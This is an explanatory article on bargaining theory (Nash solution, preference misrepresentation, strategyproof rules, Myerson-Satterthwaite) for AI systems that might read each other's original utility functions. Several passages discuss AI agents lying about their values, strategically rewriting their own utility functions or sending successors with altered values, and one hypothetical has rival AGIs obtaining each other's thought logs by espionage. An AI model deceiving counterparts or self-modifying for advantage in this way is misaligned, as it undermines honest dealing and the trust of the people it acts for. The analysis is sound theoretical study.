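# Bargaining between AI systems that can read each other's original utility functions

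## The bargaining problem and the assumption that values can be read

In game theory, two parties face a bargaining problem when both can gain from an agreement but they want different agreements. Examples include a union and an employer who would both lose by a strike, and two governments negotiating a tariff. Nash (1950) gave the subject its modern mathematical form in *The Bargaining Problem*. He asked how much each party should expect to gain from such a situation, and idealised the bargainers by assuming that both are highly rational, that they bargain equally well, and that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other".

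That last condition rarely holds between people. A seller does not know the most a buyer would pay, and the buyer has good reason not to say. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems might be different because they are computer programs, which other systems might be able to inspect. Two such systems could then work out a deal from what each really wants. But a program can rewrite itself, or its owner can rewrite it, before the inspection. Some writers on AI have therefore considered the stronger assumption that each side can read what the other wanted before anyone altered it to gain an advantage.

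### The parts of a bargaining problem

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have to divide 100 units of computing power. If they fail to agree, neither gets any. A's utility is the square root of the number of units it receives, and B's utility is the number it receives.

A *utility function* here is a numerical ranking of outcomes, including gambles, and the agent acts to maximise its expected value (the average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability). If the ranking left out gambles, A and B would look alike, since each always prefers more units to fewer. A coin toss between all 100 units and none gives A an expected utility of 5 (half of 10), the same as 25 units for certain. B values the same toss as much as 50 units for certain, so A is averse to risk while B is indifferent to it. The difference comes from the *curvature* of the two functions, meaning how fast the value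 of an extra unit falls as an agent gets more. A's first unit adds 1 to its utility and its hundredth adds about 0.05, while every unit adds the same amount to B's.

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. Nash notes that if a function represents an agent's preferences, so does the same function multiplied by any positive number, with any constant added. An even split gives A a utility of about 7 and B a utility of 50, but these numbers are on different scales, so we can't conclude that B is seven times as well off.

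The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they make no deal, which here is zero units and zero utility. Kıbrıs (2008), in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, stresses that a deal needs the consent of both sides, whereas either side can bring about disagreement alone by refusing. So neither will accept a deal that it likes less than disagreement. This excludes no deals in the example, because any share is at least as good as none.

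An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. A deal that gave A 30 units and B 60 would be inefficient because it would leave 10 units unused. The coin toss for the whole stock is also inefficient. A values the toss as much as 25 units for certain and B values it as much as 50, so a sure split of 25 for A and 75 for B would leave A equally well off and B better off. Every sure split that uses all 100 units is efficient, from everything for A to everything for B, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how to divide them.

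To settle the rest, they need a *bargaining solution*, a rule that selects an outcome based on the possible outcomes, both utility functions and the disagreement point. According to Kıbrıs, theorists understand such rules in two ways. Nash meant his rule to describe where rational bargainers would end up, while others treat a rule as a prescription that an arbitrator would apply. AI systems that both ran the same rule as a matter of policy would be closer to the second case, but without an arbitrator.

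### The Nash solution

Nash's rule is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If A receives x units, B receives the remaining 100 − x, and disagreement is worth zero to both, that product is √x × (100 − x). It is about 354 when the units are split evenly, about 379 when A gets 40, and 375 when A gets 25. It peaks at about 385 when A gets one third of the stock, or 33.3 units, and B gets 66.7.

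The general case takes two lines. Let A's utility be x^a and B's be (100 − x)^b, where the exponents a and b lie above 0 and no higher than 1, and a smaller exponent means more curvature. Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm, a ln x + b ln(100 − x). The slope of that expression is zero where a/x = b/(100 − x), and solving for x gives

x = 100a / (a + b).

With a = 1/2 and b = 1, A gets 33.3. If A's exponent were 1/4 and B's were still 1, A would get only 20. Two agents with the same exponent split evenly, whether or not they are averse to risk.

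Moving one unit from A to B, starting from the even split, shows why. A loses about 1% of its utility and B gains 2%, so the product rises. Each further unit also raises the product until A is down to 33.3, where one more would lower A's utility by 1.5% and raise B's by 1.5%. Kıbrıs works through the same problem with the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the country's tariff on European goods. When both have straight-line utilities, the Nash solution is a tariff of half the maximum. When the candidate's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to one third of the maximum. In general, an agent does better under the Nash solution when its opponent is more risk-averse, a result that Kıbrıs credits to Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler.

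This may look like a strange way to divide computing power. A ends up with half as much as B because of how A feels about gambles, and no gamble takes place. The defence of the rule is that it follows from four conditions which many people find hard to reject one at a time. In the terms that Kıbrıs uses for them:

- *Pareto optimality*: the rule selects an efficient outcome.
- *Symmetry*: if the two sides' positions are mirror images of each other, they get equal utility.
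- *Scale invariance*: changing the arbitrary zero or unit of a utility function does not change the deal.
- *Contraction independence*: if some of the possible deals turn out to be unavailable, but the one the rule selected is still there, the rule selects it again.

Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four, and the proof can be illustrated with A and B. Scale invariance lets us rescale the two utility functions so that each side's utility at the product rule's solution is exactly 1. On the new scales, no available deal gives the two sides a total of more than 2. An even split, for example, gives A 1.22 and B 0.75. (If some deal did exceed 2, a gamble between it and the proposed solution would have a product greater than 1, so the proposed solution would not have been the maximum.) Next, consider a larger, symmetrical problem in which the sides could reach any pair of utilities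 adding up to 2 or less. Symmetry and efficiency together require a solution of 1 each. The real problem has only some of those options but still includes this one, so by contraction independence it has the same solution. On the original scales, that gives A 33.3 units.

Theorists dispute the last of the four conditions most, and those who drop it arrive at other rules and other splits. For A and B, it matters more that every rule in Kıbrıs's survey depends only on the utilities the two sides can reach and on the disagreement point. Two negotiations with the same numbers get the same answer, however much they differ otherwise. Critics of the theory have attacked this feature, which they call welfarism. So if A's exponent changes from 1/2 to 1, A's share changes with it, and A gets the same share whether it always had that exponent, acquired it last week to change its share, or merely claims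 to have it.

### Stated, current and original values

This causes no trouble in Nash's paper, because nobody has a chance to tamper with the numbers. In his main worked example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter goods such as a book and a whip. The example starts with a table that correctly lists each item's utility to each man, and both men know the table. Bill cannot pretend to value his whip more than he does, or make himself value it more before the bargaining begins.

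AI systems could do either, so "A's utility function" might mean three different things. The *stated* utility function is what an agent says it wants. The *current* utility function is what the agent now acts to maximise, whether or not somebody changed it for advantage. The *original* utility function is what the agent, or the agent that made it, wanted before any change made to gain in bargaining. A system whose values changed for another reason, such as its owner giving it a new job, has not departed from its original utility function in this sense.

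For the A of the example, four situations are worth keeping apart:

| Situation | Stated | Current | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest and unchanged | √x | √x | √x |
| A lies about its values | x | √x | √x |
| A has rewritten its own values to gain in bargaining | x | x | √x |
| A has built a successor with other values and sends it to bargain | x | x | √x (A's own) |

Since equal exponents give an even split, A would like the rule to use x instead of √x, and the lower three rows show three ways to achieve this. *Current-value reading*, the ability to see the other side's current utility function, would let B expose the lie in the second row, but B would find nothing wrong in the third and fourth, where the agent it is bargaining with sincerely wants what it says it wants. *Original-value reading*, the ability to see the original utility function, would expose all three. It also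 requires much more, because B must be able to find out what A, or A's maker, used to want and why that changed. B therefore needs access to A's history as well as its present state.

### Where the assumption comes from

In January 2010, participants in an open thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, were already debating whether reading values would solve the bargaining problem. One contributor wanted an AI to represent a whole group of people without having to compare one person's utility with another's. They proposed building one AI for each member, giving it that member's utility function, and announcing that on a set date one AI, chosen at random, would take control. Until then the AIs would negotiate, with the lottery as their disagreement point. Another participant objected that members would exaggerate. Someone who wanted 6 of some good could program an AI to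 want 12 and then "concede" down to 6 in return for favours elsewhere. The participant granted that this objection would fail if one could extract a sincere and accurate utility function straight from each person's brain. A further reply disputed that exception, arguing that people can strategically rewrite their own preferences, much as an AI can, and extraction would then copy the rewritten version. Someone who did this might be less happy later, but would have got what they wanted when they made the decision.

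The assumption in its present form dates from June 2022. *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022), a short LessWrong post, describes a tutor who would work for $25 or more and a pupil to whom the lesson is worth $100. Any price from $25 to $99 leaves both better off, so they need a way to choose one. Udell suggested that each commit in advance to its own idea of a fair split, and accept worse offers only with a probability low enough that the other does not profit from making them.

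Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, asked in the comments how an agent could work out that probability without knowing the other side's utility function. If the agent believed whatever it was told, the other side could claim to have whichever function suited it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, agreed that this was a weakness and said that it applies to every rule that selects efficient outcomes. Kokotajlo said that a protocol that works except for rewarding deceit about values was arguably like a utopian legal system that works except when people in power abuse it. He then asked whether the protocol might be acceptable if the bargainers were AIs with "magic mind-reading supertechnology" that gave them access to each other's original utility functions, meaning those from "before strategic modification".

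Shlomi first replied to Udell's post that treating utility as money is usually reasonable when everything at stake has a price. Nash had used the same shortcut, but only for sums over which the utility of money is roughly a straight line. A and B both want computing power, and an observer who knew this and assumed straight lines would divide it evenly, missing the one fact about A that the Nash solution depends on. The approximation is good when the stakes are small relative to what each side already has, but the stakes are large for two AI systems dividing most of the computing power they will ever have.

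Later in the exchange, Kokotajlo said he did not worry much about honesty because the cases that concerned him most were ones in which everyone can read everyone else's mind, with some delay. Shlomi replied that successor agents and self-modifying agents would still be a problem, because someone has to give them a reason not to change their values strategically. But if the agents could also see each other's histories, he expected existing bargaining theory to be enough to make things go well, provided the agents were trying to bargain well.

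Kokotajlo answered that he did mean histories, including predecessor agents. He imagined a French and a Russian artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's), each able to deduce, like Sherlock Holmes, how the other came into being. Both still run on human hardware in human institutions that leak constantly, and computer security favors attackers over defenders, so each can also obtain logs of everything the other has thought through every round of modification. In this example, which he called fictional, neither side has agreed to open its records, and the transparency comes from espionage.

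From what he knew of bargaining theory, Shlomi thought that getting bargainers to be honest was the vast majority of what remains unsolved, while Kokotajlo thought the problem might hardly arise. They differed largely because they made different assumptions about what AI systems would be able to see. Neither offered a model or a proof, and Shlomi's expectation that known theory would suffice is an informed guess from a comment thread. If A and B could read each other's original values, this would guarantee only that the formula uses an exponent of 1/2 for A, whatever A says and however A has since changed itself. How much of the difficulty of bargaining would that remove, and what would the two systems, or the people who run them, have to build or give up to get it?

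## Why bargainers misstate their values

Suppose A and B agree to divide the 100 units by the Nash solution, and neither can read anything about the other. Each states a utility function, and they apply the rule to the stated functions. If both are honest, A gets 33.3 units. If A states x instead of √x, the exponents match and A gets 50. Measured by its real function, √x, A's utility rises from about 5.8 to about 7.1. B, which told the truth, drops from 66.7 units to 50.

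This lie would be hard to catch. A doesn't deny that it wants more computing power, which everybody already knows. It misstates only its attitude to risk, and the negotiation never gives it a gamble to accept or refuse.

### Claiming to be indifferent to risk

A needs no information about B to tell this lie. Kıbrıs turns his tariff negotiation into a game in which each side chooses what to declare, and the same numbers describe A and B. The table gives the units that A receives:

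| | B states a straight line | B states a square root |
|---|---|---|
| A states a straight line | 50 | 66.7 |
| A states a square root | 33.3 | 50 |

A does better in either column by declaring a straight line, which falsely claims that extra units never lose their value. B does better with one in either row too, because that leaves A with less. Game theorists call such an option a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other side does. Kıbrıs also considers a side that declares exactly double its real utility, which changes nothing because the Nash solution is scale-invariant.

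Kannai (1977) and Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that under the Nash solution, each side's dominant strategy is to declare the least curved utility function that fits its ranking of the options. When there is a single good to divide, that function is a straight line, so both sides declare straight lines and split the good evenly. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler's theorem that an agent does better against a more risk-averse opponent implies the same incentive, since each side then has reason to appear less risk-averse. Their theorem also holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

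To see why the straight line wins, let A state u and B state v, with both functions worth zero at zero units. The Nash solution is the split at which

u′(x)/u(x) = v′(100 − x)/v(100 − x),

where u′ and v′ are the slopes. In words, one more unit would raise either side's stated utility by the same percentage. If u flattens as x grows, its slope at x is never steeper than the line from zero to u(x), so A's ratio is never more than 1/x. A straight line reaches 1/x at every point. By stating one, A raises its ratio as far as it can go at every possible split, and this moves the balance in A's favour whatever B has stated. It also guarantees A half the stock, because at 50 units A's ratio is 1/50 and B's cannot be higher.

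In this example, the lie moves 16.7 units from B to A, and all 100 units are still in use. B can't retaliate, because the utility function it honestly reports is already a straight line. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that the more risk-averse side always gains this way, since an agent that is nearly indifferent to risk has little left to exaggerate. Once both sides act strategically, the Nash solution no longer depends on the curvature of their utility functions, and the result is the same even split A and B could have agreed on from the start.

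When there are several goods, agents can also lie about which ones they prefer. *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two goods and two buyers who have equal budgets and face prices at which everything sells. The first buyer values the first good at 10 and the second at 3, and the other buyer has the reverse tastes. If both are truthful, each gets its favourite good and a utility of 10. If the first buyer instead states values of 5 and 15, prices shift so that it gets all of the first good and a third of the second. Its real utility rises to 11 and the other buyer's falls to 6.7. With equal budgets and linear utilities, the market allocation also maximises the product of the utilities, so the same lie helps the first buyer under the Nash solution. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) covers the case where each agent can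 value an item at only 0 or 1, so agents can't exaggerate how much they want an item. In one example, an agent still raises its utility under the Nash solution from 1/2 to 11/20 by lying about which items it wants.

### Choosing from a menu

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, made a broader argument in posts on LessWrong. It assumes nothing about risk or about the form of the bargaining rule. In *Lying in negotiations*, he reasons as follows, for two players X and Y:

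1. X and Y agree on a rule that depends only on the disagreement point and the two stated utility functions.
2. X states its utility function honestly, and Y knows what it is.
3. Y goes through the possible outcomes. For each, it asks whether there is any utility function that a partner of X might have for which the rule would select that outcome. If there is, Armstrong calls the outcome *admissible*.
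4. Y picks the admissible outcome it likes best and states the utility function that goes with it.

The choice of rule therefore determines only which outcomes the liar can obtain. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, had already shown that under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the liar can obtain any outcome that both sides prefer to disagreement. The liar reports that every outcome except the one it wants is worse than no deal, which leaves the rule with one option.

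Suppose B wants 99 of the 100 units. It states that 99 or more are worth 1 to it, no deal is worth 0, and any smaller share is worth −10, perhaps because it would have to start a job it could not finish. The Nash solution then gives B 99 units and A one. B has to exaggerate heavily because the Nash solution can also be a lottery. If B put smaller shares at 0 instead of −10, the solution would be a lottery giving A a 44% chance of all 100 units. Armstrong says that when an honest agent faces such a liar, insisting on a fair share of the gains amounts to "gain epsilon more than the default point, while thinking you got a good deal", where epsilon is a tiny amount.

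How much damage a liar can do depends on which statements the other side will accept. Crawford and Varian's result, in which B could gain nothing by lying, assumes that every declared function rises with the number of units and never gets steeper. B's story about the 99 units breaks the second condition. If A rejects any statement that breaks either condition, a lying B can get at most 66.7 units from an honest A, which is what it would get by being honest. Under the same restriction, a lying A can get at most 50 units from an honest B.

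Armstrong's liar also has to know its partner's utility function, so if B could read A's values and A could not read B's, B would have the information it needs to lie. As remedies, he suggests that agents hide their own values or bargain with many partners at once so that no single lie suits them all. They could also work out what the other side really wants by inspecting its code, history and reactions, and perhaps refuse to trade with anyone who makes this difficult. His remaining suggestion is to use only rules that are hard to exploit, which he calls "the counsel of despair" because it gives up most of the gains from trade.

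### Rules that no lie can beat

A rule is *strategyproof* if no bargainer can gain by misstating its utility function. Armstrong's example is to toss a coin and let the winner decide everything. Y can still change the outcome by changing its claim, since half the time it gets whatever it claims to want, but it does best by claiming what it really wants.

In an earlier proof, Armstrong showed that any bargaining rule that is efficient and treats both sides alike rewards lying in some problem. Suppose X and Y have options worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55) to them. If both are honest, the rule has to select (0.95, 0.95). If Y claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to it, Y gains whenever the rule responds with a lottery between (0, 1) and the option now stated as (0.95, 0.4). To prevent that, the rule would have to stay between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0). But X can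 produce the same set of stated values from a different problem, with options worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), by claiming that the last two are worth 0.95 and 0.6 to it. Honesty would bring X 0.55 there, while any outcome between the stated (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0) is really worth at least 0.6 to it. A rule that prevents Y from gaining by lying in the first problem therefore lets X gain by lying in the second.

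In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard had already characterised strategyproof rules for groups of any size. He considers schemes in which each person ranks the options without ties and the scheme gives each option a probability. He calls a scheme *unilateral* if only one person can affect the result, and *duple* if it can select only one of two fixed options. He proves that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over schemes of these two types. If the scheme must also select only efficient outcomes, it has to be a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person with fixed probabilities and gives that person their favourite option. If the lottery itself must be efficient before the draw, the same person must dictate every time.

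For A and B, a random dictatorship with equal chances is the coin toss for the whole stock. The gamble is inefficient before the toss, although the result is efficient whoever wins.

Gibbard's theorem does not cover the Nash solution as it stands, because his voters submit only rankings and Nash's rule also uses curvature. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, allowed strategies of any kind but only finitely many per player, and there are infinitely many utility functions to declare. Hylland (1980) closed this gap by proving that, even when people submit full utility functions, the only strategyproof scheme that meets a weak unanimity condition (roughly, that an option wins if it is everyone's favourite) is a random dictatorship. Bhaskar Dutta, Peters and Sen give a new proof in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. Allowing ties in people's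 rankings does little to avoid this result. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), Hylland and Nandeibam showed that the scheme must still be a weaker form of random dictatorship.

These theorems still don't quite fit A and B. They allow people to rank the options in any order, whereas everyone knows that A and B each want more units. For them, "always split evenly" is strategyproof, because it ignores what they state, and efficient, yet it isn't a random dictatorship. *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal*, by Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2014), is closer to this case. They prove that if a voting rule makes honesty the best policy and meets a mild continuity condition, it can use only people's rankings, and they say that this holds however the model restricts the rankings. Such a rule can't distinguish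 √x from x. Since A's and B's rankings are already public, it would produce the same split whatever they said. If they want the split to reflect A's aversion to risk, they will probably have to accept a rule that rewards lying, or learn about that aversion in some way other than asking.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, explores a compromise in which a rule has to remove the temptation to lie only for people with certain utility functions. He finds rules that leave less to chance than a random dictatorship and still give voters no reason to lie if they value their favourite option far more than any other. But if some voters are nearly indifferent between their top two options, no efficient rule that removes their reason to lie can do much better than a random dictatorship. The compromise suits voters with a clear favourite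 better than it suits A and B, for whom the hundredth unit is worth no more than the ninety-ninth.

### When both sides lie

Armstrong expected a much worse result if both sides lie using his method than if one side lies to an honest partner. Unless one outcome is best for everyone, he wrote, they end up at the disagreement point. For example, if A and B each claim to need 99 units, no split satisfies both claims, and they get nothing.

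Either side could do better by changing its claim, though. If B claims to need 99 units, A could tell the truth and get one unit instead of none. The pair of claims is therefore not a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no one would gain by changing only their own. Each side has picked the lie that works best on an honest partner, but the other side is lying too. Collapse can be an equilibrium if both claim to need all 100 units, since neither then gains by backing down alone. Armstrong left open whether rounds of lying and counter-lying would settle down, and whether lying is still rational for someone who doesn't know the other side's preferences.

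Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analyses a game in which two agents divide several goods. Each declares a utility function, which must rise with the amount of each good and must not show a taste for risk, and proposes how to break ties. A bargaining solution such as Nash's then determines the division. Suppose instead that each agent started with half of every good and they traded at prices that balanced supply and demand. Sobel proves that the resulting allocation, calculated from their *true* utilities, is always an equilibrium outcome of the declaration game. The agents can reach it while misstating their utilities, and neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

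Bargainers misstate their values because a declared utility function can serve as a list of prices for the other side. Suppose A and B also have 100 units of data storage to divide, and B states that a unit of computing power is worth 2 to it and a unit of storage 1. The whole stock is then worth 300 on B's stated scale. The Nash solution always gives each side at least half of its stated utility for the whole stock, so B will get goods worth at least 150. Whatever A states, it gets goods worth at most 150 on B's scale, like a shopper who has 150 to spend at prices of 2 and 1. A can do no better than the bundle it really likes most within that budget. If A declares the same weights, B faces the same prices. When the two preferred bundles add up to the stock, neither side can do better, and the result is what a market would have produced. With only one good there is nothing to trade, so each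 keeps its 50 units, as in Crawford and Varian's result.

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends this to agents who start with different amounts, to larger groups and to public goods. He also proves the converse for the exchange of private goods. If two agents are in equilibrium and both declare linear utilities, the allocation must be a market outcome under their true utilities, where no one can buy more than the total supply. The same is true of larger groups if everyone would rather have some of each good than go without one. The converse holds for every bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement, so the choice among such rules stops mattering once everyone lies in this way. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, finds that market outcomes are also equilibria under a rule that rescales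 everyone's utility and maximises the sum, and gives conditions under which they are the only equilibria without randomised declarations.

These results are more informative about waste than about who gets what. In Adsul and colleagues' market with two buyers, every equilibrium is efficient, and one gives both buyers what they would have got by being honest. But there are many others. The first buyer does best in the one where both buyers state the second buyer's true values, and the reverse is true for the second buyer. In the example with two goods, the first buyer's utility could therefore be anywhere from 6.5 to about 11. With three or more buyers, some equilibria are inefficient. Agents also don't have to declare straight lines. Sobel gave an example of equilibria in which they don't, and Kıbrıs warns that outcomes after manipulation may be inefficient. He suggests that a planner could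 avoid this by accepting only straight-line declarations.

When both bargainers lie, the lies sometimes cancel out. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies users who give a utility function to a learning program that plays a repeated game for them. In one class of two-player games, where each player has two moves and their interests are opposed, a user can gain by giving the program false values. But when both users do this and reach an equilibrium, they get the same utilities as if both had told the truth. The lies don't cancel out in the running example, because only A has room to exaggerate.

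Two assumptions account for most of the difference between the collapse in Armstrong's model and the market-like results. Armstrong lets each side make any claim, including that a small share is worse than none, and has each side lie as though the other were honest. Sobel and Kıbrıs allow only a limited set of claims and look for claims that are best replies to each other. They also assume finely divisible goods, while Armstrong's agents choose from a list of separate outcomes, which may not include a compromise.

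Gómez relaxes only the limit on claims. His agents can pretend to enjoy risk, although they still have to say that more is better. If their claims are too extreme for the Nash solution to work as usual, a coin toss decides who gets everything. In his example, the agents have the same utilities as A and B. When they could claim only aversion to risk or indifference to it, A was sure of 50 units. Now any split that gives A between 25 and 50 can be an equilibrium, because the toss is worth 25 sure units to A and 50 to B, and neither will settle for less. The toss itself can also be a wasteful equilibrium if both claim too much. The side that can commit to a claim first has the advantage, and if that is B, it can hold A to about 25.

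Gómez thinks it reasonable to limit claims when an arbitrator runs the procedure, but sees no reason why a liar would respect the limit without one. Two AI systems would have no arbitrator, so the limit would have to come from what each can check about the other. If each could verify only that the other always wants more units and never enjoys risk, they could reject the claims that lead to collapse or to a coin toss. But A could still claim to be indifferent to risk and take its 50 units. B would need to know the curvature of A's utility function to bring A back to 33.3.

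## What is gained when true values are known

A is more risk-averse than B, but if B can read A's original utility function, A can no longer pretend to be indifferent to risk. A's share under the Nash solution then falls from 50 units of computing power back to 33.3. B gains the difference, so the total computing power doesn't change. B loses nothing when A reads its utility function, because it had nothing to exaggerate.

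Reading each other's utility functions can also save deals that would otherwise fail. A buyer and a seller often don't know whether any price would suit them both, and they can miss a good trade by holding out for a better price. A and B don't have this problem, as long as they reject the extreme claims that lead to collapse, because both know from the start that any share is better than none.

### Trades that fail because values are private

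Suppose a seller owns an item worth s to it and b to a buyer. The two values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. Both are risk-neutral, so their utility is money. A trade creates a gain of b − s, and the price only divides that gain between them.

If both values are public, the two sides can trade whenever b is greater than s. This happens half the time, and the gap between the values then averages 1/3, so the expected gain is 1/6, or about 0.167.

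Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a *double auction* in which each side's value is private. The seller names an asking price and the buyer names an offer. They trade only if the offer is at least as high as the asking price, and the price is halfway between the two. With honest bids, they would never miss a worthwhile trade. But the seller's asking price helps set the price it receives, so it asks for more than the item is worth to it and accepts some risk of losing the sale. The buyer offers less than the item is worth to it for the same reason. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If s is 0.3 and b is 0.8, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers about 0.62, and they trade at about 0.53. If b is only 0.5, the buyer offers about 0.42 and they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

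In this equilibrium, they trade only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. To find the expected gain, let d be the smallest gap at which two parties trade. The chance of a gap that large is (1 − d)²/2, and such gaps average (1 + 2d)/3, so the expected gain is

(1 − d)²/2 × (1 + 2d)/3.

Suppose a buyer's and a seller's values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least d. The expected gain from trade is 1/6 when d is 0. When d is 1/4, the chance of trade is 9/32 and the average gain per trade is 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64, or about 0.141. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reports that the traders get 84% of the possible gains and lose 16% to private information.

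### Why no procedure avoids the loss

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can beat the double auction's 9/64 in this example, and that a similar loss is unavoidable much more generally. They assume that both sides are indifferent to risk, that their values are independent, and that each value could fall anywhere in some range. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. Neither side takes part if it expects to lose by doing so, and nobody outside puts in money. Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the two trade exactly when b is greater than s.

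The proof uses the *revelation principle* to cover every possible bargaining procedure at once. For any equilibrium of any form of haggling, a neutral program could take each side's reported value and make the moves that a bargainer with that value would have made. If a bargainer could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained by changing its moves in the original haggling, which would then not have been in equilibrium. So it is enough to show that no program can both get honest reports and make every worthwhile trade.

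Such a program could get honest reports by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Each side's report would then affect whether the trade happens but not its own price, so both would do best to report honestly. But each side would receive the whole gain, b − s, while the trade creates that gain only once. The program would have to cover the difference, which averages 1/6. An entry fee wouldn't help, because a seller with s = 1 or a buyer with b = 0 expects no gain and would refuse to pay. Ausubel and colleagues show that any other efficient procedure gives each side the same expected gains, apart from a fixed fee or payment, so it has the same shortfall. Full efficiency therefore needs an outside subsidy of 1/6, which equals the total expected gain from trade.

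Without a subsidy, the two sides have to give up some trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in the uniform example, the gap between the values must average at least 1/2 over the trades that take place. If the two sides made every worthwhile trade, the average would be 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average while losing the least gain. If only trades with a gap of at least d take place, the average is (1 + 2d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d is 1/4. The double auction has the same cutoff, so its average gain of 9/64 is the most that any procedure can achieve.

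Even this requires a kind of commitment. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in 7 of 32 cases, the bids reveal a gain that is positive but smaller than 1/4. Both sides then know they could trade profitably, but the rules require them to walk away. If they expected to reopen talks in such cases, they would bid differently.

The theorem does not apply when everybody knows that a trade is worthwhile. If a tutor's lowest acceptable fee is certainly below $60 and the lesson is certainly worth more than that to the pupil, a fixed price of $60 always works. Efficient trade may also be possible when the two values are correlated. With many buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks roughly with the inverse square of the number on each side. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists another exception, in which the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party can absorb surpluses and deficits. Two AI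 systems that can deal only with each other would have no competitors or third party to help them.

Beyond the uniform example, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information loses at most half of the possible gains if values are independent and the median seller values the item less than the median buyer does. When values are not independent, all the gains can be lost. Suppose only the seller knows the quality of a used car, and any car is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the seller. If the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, every trade would be worthwhile. But at any price p, only sellers who value their car below p will sell. Those cars are worth p/2 to their owners on average, and so 0.75p to the buyer, who would lose money. Ausubel and colleagues report that no voluntary procedure produces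 any trade in this case. If the buyer could see what the car was worth to the seller, the two could make every trade.

### When only one side can read

A seller that knows nothing about b might skip the auction and name a final price, p. It gains p − s with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is largest when p is halfway between s and 1. For a given s, the buyer accepts this price with probability (1 − s)/2, and b − s averages 3(1 − s)/4 when it does, so the expected gain from trade is 3(1 − s)²/8. Averaged over all values of s, this is 1/8.

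If the seller can read b before it names the price, it can charge just under b whenever b is greater than s. Every worthwhile trade happens, so the total expected gain is back to 1/6, but the buyer gets almost none of it.

| | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known, gain split evenly | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Values private, double auction | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
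| Values private, seller names a final price | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Seller reads the buyer and names a final price | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

When the seller names the price, letting it read the buyer raises the total gain by a third but leaves the buyer worse off. Reading the seller in return would not help the buyer, because the seller could still charge just under b. The agreement to split the gain evenly protects the buyer in the top row. So if reading requires the buyer's consent, the buyer should first ask how the seller will use what it learns.

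Refusing to disclose a utility function can also reveal information about it. Suppose B thinks that A's exponent is equally likely to be 1, 1/2 or 1/4. A can prove which it is but can't fake a proof, and if A shows nothing, they apply the Nash solution to B's average estimate of 7/12, which gives A 36.8 units. If A's exponent were 1, A would prove it and get 50. B would therefore take silence to mean an exponent of 1/2 or 1/4, which average 3/8 and give A 27.3 units. The real A, with an exponent of 1/2, does better to prove it and get 33.3. Only an A with an exponent of 1/4 has no reason to prove it, so B can infer that exponent from silence.

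Economists call this *unraveling*. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace the idea to 1981 papers by Milgrom and Grossman, and note that unraveling can fail if disclosure is costly or if nobody is sure that the silent party has any proof to show. It also gives the buyer no reason to disclose its value when the seller sets the price, because a buyer that proves its exact value will have to pay nearly all of it and so gains almost nothing, even if the proof saves the trade.

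The buyer might do better to prove less than its exact value. Suppose the seller values the item at 0, so it charges 1/2 when it knows nothing about the buyer's value b. If buyers with values below 1/2 can prove only that, the seller will charge them 1/4, and those with values above 1/4 will buy. The seller still charges everyone else 1/2. The seller and some buyers gain, nobody loses, and the expected total gain from trade rises from 3/8 to 15/32. If the seller could read b exactly, the total would reach its maximum of 1/2, but the seller would get all of it.

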